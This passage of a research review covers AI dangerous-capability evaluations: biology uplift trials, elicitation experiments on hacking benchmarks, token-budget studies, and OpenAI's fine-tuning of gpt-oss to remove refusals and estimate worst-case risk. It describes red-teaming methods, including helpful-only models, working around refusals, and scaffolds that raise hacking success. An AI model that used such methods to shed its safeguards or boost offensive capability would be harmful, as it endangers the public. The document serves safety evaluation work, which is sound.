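OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. The lack of significance depends on a correction for making many comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups gave 50 possible comparisons, and two or three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It also pointed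 out that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a helpful-only version of GPT-4, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The study therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because of their expertise or because their model didn't refuse.

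Walsh (2024) argued that both organisations may have overstated their conclusions. RAND's public summary said that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but its study tested only whether models improved written plans.

### Anthropic's trials and the decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's early trials also found little uplift. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift. In a laboratory pilot the same year, eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift in the pilot, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. If beginners can manage basic procedures without a model, a trial of those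 procedures has little room to show that a model helps.

Planning trials gave clearer results in 2025. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten contractors spend up to two days writing a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of steps. The internet group averaged 25% ± 13, the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, 42% ± 11, and the group with Opus 4 63% ± 13. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All the plans contained critical failures.

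Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to rule out the danger. The uncertainty in the scores supports that judgement, because the ratio would have been more than three if the internet group's true average had been 20%, which is well within the stated range. The threshold of five was of little use with this scoring, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's 25%.

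Deloitte's specialists also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, and the model scored 83% on one of two long virology tasks, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters that check users' messages and the model's replies in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level, although the two models' score ranges overlapped.

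In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described the launch of Claude Opus 4 as the first real test of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests supported the stricter safeguards, a decision Anthropic had called "precautionary and provisional". The tests do not establish that Opus 4 could have enabled a novice to build a working weapon, and the critical failures suggest that it could not. But under Anthropic's policy, the question was whether the company could rule out that danger, and a trial with about ten people in each group was unlikely to do so for a model that had more than doubled participants' scores.

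In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carries a gene for a green glow.

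The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The comparison group could search the web and watch videos. The other group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and shuffled the two groups' samples, so the people measuring them did not know which group each came from. The team registered its main outcome in advance, so it could not later choose whichever result looked best.

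Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), one fewer than the five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The model group seemed to do better on the smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis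 after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned result and is better treated as something to test in the next trial.

### Novices at a computer

A trial with no laboratory work had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered most of the shorter questions, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, usually did one long task each.

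With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. The odds rose roughly fourfold, from one success for every 19 failures to one for about every five.

The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22% for experts. That test's all-or-nothing marking exaggerates differences. Also, most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model. These weaknesses could inflate the gain but are unlikely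 to account for all of it.

The exception was a long virology problem, on which the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. The researchers had given every participant the paper that explained the underlying method, and they suspect this removed much of the model's advantage, because nobody had to find the key source.

AISI has found a similar gain in written laboratory work. According to CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The share who would succeed with a model depends on how many could do it with the internet alone. If one in ten could, about one in three would succeed with a model, and if half could, about four in five would.

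### Trials of newer models

As models improved, Anthropic turned to more skilled participants. Its trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models* (2026), an online summary. *Section 2* reports that in a virology planning task, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete procedure. In a second trial based on a catastrophic scenario, nobody wrote a plan that the graders considered both much improved by the model and likely to work.

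The improvement with Mythos Preview suggests that the trial can detect progress, but Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor by a full critical failure. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful for this task or the result depended on who happened to take part. If the difference was due to chance, part of the gain with Mythos Preview could be too.

A trial from November 2026 had no internet group. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes novices who spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with only one tool, either an early version of a model called Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. The trial could therefore compare Beam with a model people already have, but it could not show what either model adds to a search engine. According to the report, the result was not statistically significant and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

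### Why plans improve more than bench work

The need for hands-on skill could explain the overall result of the Active Site trial, but it fits the details less well. A model can describe healthy cells, but a beginner still has to recognise them under a microscope, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, growing cells is supposed to depend on skills that people learn by watching a colleague, yet more than half the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help more with this task than with any other.

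Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models made mistakes. Participants had to choose the correct fragments and chemicals, which depends largely on having the right information, and the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with a model submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right materials. One wrong fragment can stop the work in a laboratory, even though a grader might give a written plan with the same error most of the marks.

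Inexperience with models probably held people back too. Participants in the Active Site trial had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, though photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Novices in the computer study also used models poorly and still gained a great deal. Inexperience may have reduced the gains in both studies, but it does not explain why the gain was so much larger in the computer study.

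The age of the models explains even less of that gap, because both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Age matters more when comparing RAND's result with Anthropic's planning trials. Anthropic attributes the difference to better models, and that is probably part of the explanation. But RAND's teams had relevant experience and seven weeks to search the internet, while Anthropic's participants had two days, and people short of time may gain more from an assistant that answers immediately.

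Small samples make all of these results uncertain, and the contrast between planning and laboratory work is less certain than it looks. The interval for completing Active Site's core tasks extends to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out a proportional gain as large as the 2.53 that Anthropic found for plans.

How researchers define success matters at least as much as any of these. Anthropic gave partial credit for each step of a plan. If it had counted only plans without critical failures, both groups would have scored zero. Active Site's main measure counted only people who finished everything, but its step-by-step measure, which is closer to Anthropic's, favoured the group with models. Written answers also let participants hand in the model's own words, which they cannot do in a laboratory task. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with models were about 38 words longer and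 often seemed to contain text the model had written. OpenAI wondered whether its participants' higher completeness scores reflected better knowledge or just fuller notes.

These explanations do not account for all of the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The evidence favours that conclusion, but it does not support treating hands-on skill as a barrier that better information cannot lower.

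### Whose skill a trial measures

The best model working alone beat novices with models on most of the computer tasks for which Zhang and colleagues had both results. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices scored 25%. The novices must sometimes have rejected good advice, asked the wrong question or chosen the worse of two answers. Most tried to check what the models told them, but people who know little biology have few ways to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Even when they said they were completely certain, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time.

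A trial measures a model and a person together. This is useful if the threat is a beginner working alone, because a real beginner would have the same difficulties as a beginner in the trial. But a trial with beginners may not show testers the most anyone could get from the model, because someone with better judgement, or the same beginner after a year of practice, might do far better with it.

Novices working with a model can also outscore the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Testers who want an upper estimate of what assisted novices can do therefore cannot rely on the model's solo score either.

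RAND added three teams to explore this. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or models, and the third was highly experienced with models but had no background in biology or operations. AI CERTs reports that the third team's plan scored highest of all 15. One team's result is weak evidence, but it is a reason to recruit people who are good at using models as well as people who know biology.

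Experienced biologists may matter more than novices, since they start closer to a dangerous result and can recognise bad advice. But trials with them are harder to run. Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, explains in an essay for METR (2026) that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure, and such work needs stricter oversight.

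### Whether a null result is reassuring

Righetti thinks the Active Site result should lower people's estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They misjudged how hard the work was and how much the models would help, and several lowered their estimates of the danger somewhat. People who had inferred a large practical benefit from the models' high test scores had good reason to change their minds.

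One reason not to be reassured by this result is that few participants finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. In the internet group 6.6% succeeded, and at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

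Both sides can accept that the trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. They can still disagree about whether a modest effect matters, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what other obstacles they would face. Participants in the trial had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, get the materials and combine the tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently did not expect laboratory success to lead directly to attacks, but a doubling would still be serious.

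In the comparison group, five people with almost no experience completed all the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. The small number who succeeded shows that the work is hard, but some beginners can do it without a teacher.

### How long a result lasts

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Participants could switch to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks or so, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. A null result goes out of date quickly because it doesn't show whether stronger models would help. This one may do so especially quickly, since some of the failures came from wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make significantly fewer such errors. A clear positive result stays relevant for longer because later models are unlikely to be less helpful, although developers may add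 safeguards that block the help.

The trial's baseline will stay useful longer than its other results. About one novice in fifteen finished the core tasks without a model, which gives later researchers a realistic figure for planning how many people to recruit. At that success rate, they would need far more than 153 participants to detect a modest improvement reliably, unless they choose easier tasks, allow more time or measure progress step by step.

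Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker question tests still predict human performance. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once researchers have recruited the participants. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. In September 2026, the outside reviewer MCNAIR also urged Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants, after assessing the company's judgement on Mythos 5.1.

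The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial after release finds that the model is dangerous, and that a few months of higher risk before then are tolerable. In its essay, METR therefore also advises companies to build the safeguards before any trial shows a need for them. An open-weight model would need its trial before publication, because its developer cannot tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

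## Experiments that change only how the model is probed

Researchers can run one model on the same tasks several times and change only how they probe it, for example by varying the prompts, tools or token budget, or by training it further. Any consistent change in the score then comes from the probing. These experiments measure the elicitation gap directly, but a better method than any the researchers tried could reveal a larger gap.

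### The first measurements

METR ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 to help decide how large a safety margin should be. Its staff built a series of agents on GPT-4, each with more help than the last, and gave them 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and looking up facts. Before OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, it completed about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's later training added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, with GPT-4.

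METR then added better prompts, more tools, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at every step. Together, these changes added only eight points, which could have been chance. METR took the result as some evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently. But its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26 points may overstate what OpenAI's training added. They also lacked full access to the model and could not try every kind of further training. Two ready-made agents from other developers did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent on the same model, so testers can easily lower a score by accident.

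Models made much larger gains on hacking tests that year, partly because the original testers had given them so little to work with. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, a model received a short program and had to reply with one input that would trigger a flaw in it. The model could not write out any reasoning or run the program. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, reran the tests as a project called Naptime. They gave the models room to reason, tools for examining and running the programs, and several independent attempts, each checked automatically. On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's results to a perfect 1.00.

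The extra attempts account for only a little of that rise. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with 20 attempts under Meta's set-up, and 0.71 with a single attempt using Naptime's tools.

On a harder group of tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but that comparison overstates Naptime's benefit. Glazunov and Brand had also made the test better at detecting crashes, and some of the programs turned out to have an easier solution than Meta intended. On the corrected tests, with 20 attempts under each approach, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's approach and 0.55 with Naptime. Better probing therefore raised the score by 0.23, less than half of the 0.52 rise in the first comparison.

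Weaker models gained less. With 20 attempts under each set-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the first group of tests under Meta's and only 0.21 under Naptime, because smaller models struggled to use the tools reliably. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, then 0.72 once the prompt stated the goal explicitly. Under METR's guidelines, that failure would probably count as spurious, since adding one sentence to the prompt fixed it.

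Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed to improve substantially before they would affect security researchers' daily work. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the project's successor then found an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its developers to fix it before release. So better probing led to at least one discovery outside the artificial tests.

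In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research tested an agent on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school hacking puzzles. The agent solved 95% of them, whereas earlier papers had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. Those papers used slightly different selections of puzzles, and some used other models, so better probing does not explain the whole difference. The study's own results with GPT-4o allow a cleaner comparison. The model solved 30% of the puzzles with one attempt at each and 50% with ten, both under the benchmark's basic set-up. It solved 92% with five attempts and a scaffold that let it reason before acting, plan, use more tools and work for longer. The 95% score came from having another OpenAI model, o1-preview, do the planning.

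No single improvement was essential. The agent still solved 91% without the planning step, 91% without the extra software, and 90% with a third as many turns. When one improvement was missing, the others seem to have made up for it, so a tester might get most of the gain without finding exactly the right combination.

The result has two weaknesses. The agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different puzzle, which suggests that some answers were in its training data. But GPT-4o had the same training data when it scored 30%, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues also refined the agent over several weeks on the same puzzles they used to score it, so it might do worse on new ones.

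In larger simulated networks, the toolkit can matter more than the model. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) tested several AI hacking systems on networks of 22 to 50 machines. Its toolkit lets the model choose its next aim in broad terms and leaves the detailed commands to specialised software. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one of its targets in 37 of 40 networks with this toolkit, and in three with the best alternative system. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, also succeeded in most of the networks with the toolkit.

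Incalmo contains much human expertise, so the 37 successes overstate what Sonnet 4 knows about hacking. They are more relevant to what an attacker could do with Sonnet 4, because Singer and colleagues published the toolkit and people can use it without having all that expertise. But the experiment covered only known flaws, so it can't show how either model would do when an attacker has to discover a new one.

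These experiments used different tasks and scores, which makes their gains hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure, the "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and training the model with eight times as much computing power would have done the same. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is then eight.

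The review by Davidson and colleagues is the source of the estimate, cited by the AI Security Institute, that better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Most of the techniques in the review were equivalent to more than five times the compute, and some to more than 20, so 20 is not an upper limit. Where a technique involved further training, this typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Davidson and colleagues reviewed other people's results and ran no experiments of their own, and a technique that helps greatly with one task may do nothing for another.

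### What a larger budget buys

Increasing a token budget takes no special skill, so its effect is easier to study than that of a clever scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured this effect for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. "Inference compute" is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task.

The study ran six models on five main tests, which cover mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. Three of the models were from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also used results that AISI had already collected from ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and from five models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The token limit for each run was 5 to 30 million on the main tests, 50 million on a hacking puzzle and 100 million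 on the network. Every main run used the same simple scaffold. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, though the run ended if they kept giving the same one. In half of the main runs, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether the answer was right and could try again if not. In the hacking runs, the model always learned whether it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic for an attack.

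The table compares the budgets testers normally use with the larger ones in the study. Where testers use a range, the table gives the top of the range.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
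| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small partly because testers already use a large token budget on it. The study did not quite double that budget, while it increased the FrontierMath budget tenfold. On HealthBench, the clearest case of extra tokens making little difference, a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models.

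On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. To decide whether a model was still improving, McFadyen and colleagues looked at how much it gained from the last doubling of its budget and converted this into a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

AISI counted a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as continued improvement. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling is enough. Each model made 355 runs (71 puzzles, five times each), so two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would have met the standard. The result therefore shows that AISI had not found the models' limit, but not that the limit is far away.

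On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off earlier because it seems to have run out of steps it could do. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off earlier, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

Letting models answer more than once often helped more than giving them extra tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a larger token budget added 0.3 points, while further submissions added 14.4 points to the first answer's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether their answers were correct and 9.3 when they were not. Even without feedback, the study gave credit if any answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often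 found a good answer and then made it worse.

McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of progress to find out why newer models do better. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes lucky single successes. Efficiency is how few tokens the model writes to solve a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task, and an average score mixes this with reach.

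Newer models had greater reach on all six tests that the researchers could analyse in this way, greater reliability on five, and greater efficiency on only four. The additional tasks that newer models solved tended to be harder and take more tokens, which may make these models look less efficient than they are, but the overall pattern held on tasks that every model could solve. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, so testers who keep the same budget from year to year may underestimate progress.

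McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. They regard their figures as a lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and did not look for the best method for each test. Some FrontierMath problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

### When more effort buys little

An exercise by members of the testing network NAAIMES found much smaller effects (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, January 2026). In the hacking part, the testers ran two unnamed models on InterCode-CTF and the harder Cybench puzzles, and varied the prompts, tools, token budget and randomness of the output. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. Most of the gains from a larger budget came within the first million tokens, and raising the budget from 2.5 to 5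 million added almost nothing.

One of the models used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling its token budget barely raised its score, because it was spending the tokens on approaches that didn't work. A run that hits its limit would not necessarily have gone better with more tokens, so testers have to try a larger budget or read the record of the run to find out.

The models in this exercise were weak at the harder puzzles, each solving only about a tenth of Cybench. That probably explains much of the difference from AISI's study, in which stronger models used large budgets to solve more tasks. The tool experiment was also milder than it sounds, because the testers removed the models' direct access to a tool but left the underlying software in place, and the models found simple ways to reach it. But on InterCode-CTF, losing direct access to the programming language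 Python multiplied token use by 13 for one model and 120 for the other, so the same change could have lowered their scores much more under a tight budget.

Repeated attempts remained useful, since each model solved about half of the InterCode-CTF puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others.

In *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer found that how much a larger budget helped depended on the kind of work. They capped the dollars spent on each attempt and calculated what each model would have scored if it had stopped at 80 cents. On Cybench, spending beyond 80 cents added 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 for the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash, and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved most of its puzzles cheaply.

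In a test of defensive work, agents searched a company's records to reconstruct an attack. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points (plausible range −4.9 to +6.9). The agent made more searches but found little more of the evidence it needed. The test is public and several years old, and some models scored about half the points without looking at any records, so its absolute scores are a poor measure of investigative skill.

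The largest change in the study followed account verification, not a change in budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 9.4% on Cybench, which mostly reflected refusals, since it refused about nine in ten attempts. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2% in a second run. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to verification, because the runs took place on different dates and other things may have changed.

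### Training a model for the worst case

Attackers who have a model's weights can also train it further. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such training could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version to stop refusing, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

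OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of extra training on a finished one. The company used its own best methods, which few outsiders could match at the time. It did not release the resulting models and described its procedure only in outline.

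On one biology test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the further-trained version outscored the human experts. The rise came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater ability. On tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the further-trained version still fell short of the experts, although OpenAI had aimed some of the training at that weakness. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either.

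Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a model that OpenAI had placed below its High level of risk. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two were about equal on SecureBio's tests, and the trained gpt-oss did worse at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training.

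OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss, and the version with extra training scored slightly higher overall than other open-weight models. Those models had not received the same extra training, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

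The experiment could estimate the worst case only with the methods available in 2025. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and used the findings in deciding to release it. An outside group with the same access and budget could check whether OpenAI had missed a stronger method.

### Whether skill matters less as models improve

Some of these results suggest that newer models depend less on the person testing them. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting their budget across ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the later models did worse with the split budget than with one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models also tended to gain less from repeated submissions, because they were more often right the first time. A strong model can plan, notice a mistake and start again by itself, which a good scaffold used to do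 for it. The agents AISI tested on its Zero Energy network broke in even though they were given little more than a goal.

Part of this trend may arise because the tests limit how much scores can rise. If a model already solves 90% of the tasks, even the most skilled tester can add only ten percentage points, so its elicitation gap will look small, though it may be large on a harder test. The trends are also based on only six models per test, too few to be confident that they will continue.

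Other forms of help seem to benefit strong models more than weak ones. Naptime's tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results but did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In AISI's study, the newer models usually made better use of very large token budgets. A tester without such a budget could miss abilities that a well-funded attacker would find, however good the tester's prompts are. The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that refusals can matter even more.

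On this evidence, the wording of a prompt and running many short attempts probably matter less than in 2024, while money and access to a model that does not refuse matter at least as much. Specialised toolkits are harder to judge, because Incalmo's large gains came with models from 2025 or earlier. None of these studies asked both beginners and experts to draw out the abilities of the same series of models, which would be the most direct way to find out whether skill is becoming less important.

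If attackers need less skill, testers may find it easier to match them, but they also have less excuse for a weak set-up. Anyone reading a low score needs to know which model the testers used and when, what tools it had, and how much compute it could use.

### What published papers leave out

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that most academic papers do not give these details. The researchers found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used an AI model to extract the details from each paper and checked a sample by hand. The disclosure figures below come from the papers whose full text they could read, about a quarter of the total.

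Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% said whether the model had any in the test. Only 18.4% of papers gave the test date, which matters because companies can change a model without changing its name. Far more, 71.9%, described their prompts. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, reported every setting that applied to their model.

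The audit covered applied research, not the reports of frontier red teams, which may disclose more. Researchers who leave out details may still have chosen a good set-up, but readers cannot tell whether a failure reflects the model or the test, and many papers lead them to blame the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested.

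That model is often well behind the best one available. In the typical paper, the gap was 10.45 points on an index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate assumes that most tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave both a date and a model with a score on the index, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between the two.

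Few papers report every applicable setting, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the first months of 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and want journals and funders to require it. They also want funders to pay for access to current models, because readers can learn little about what a new model can do from even a fully documented test of an old one.

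## Forecasts of the next models, and how earlier ones fared

Because new protections take time to build, developers also have to estimate what their next model will be able to do. Researchers have published four ways to do this. Developers can extend the trend in past results, predict a model's score on a dangerous task from its general ability, or ask people with a good record of forecasting. They can also treat the best result skilled testers get from today's model as a preview of what ordinary users will get from a later one.

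### Extending a trend

Forecasters often extend the trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling continues at a steady rate, the horizon after t months will be

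h = h₀ × 2^(t/d),

where h₀ is the horizon now and d is the doubling time in months. For November 2027 this gives 27 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 270 hours. But in 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months from models going back to 2019, and with that figure the answer is about 90 hours. For someone working 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work and 90 hours is a little over two.

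When METR repeated the long-run calculation in January 2026 with partly new estimates, it got the same doubling time, 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. The slower rate therefore describes the whole period since 2019 fairly well. The faster rate fits recent models better but is based on fewer of them. Forecasters cannot tell from the data which period next year will resemble, so they have to use their judgment.

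METR cannot observe a horizon directly. It times skilled people on its tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. In the version that METR (2026) set out in March, the chance p that a model completes a task of length L is

p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β).

When a task's length L equals the horizon h, the chance of success is one half. The number β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If two models both have a horizon of 16 hours, one with a β of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but one with a β of 0.5 is that reliable only on one-hour tasks.

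METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The professionals METR times know as little about each project as a new employee would. A model's success can also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

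### Why the sums mislead

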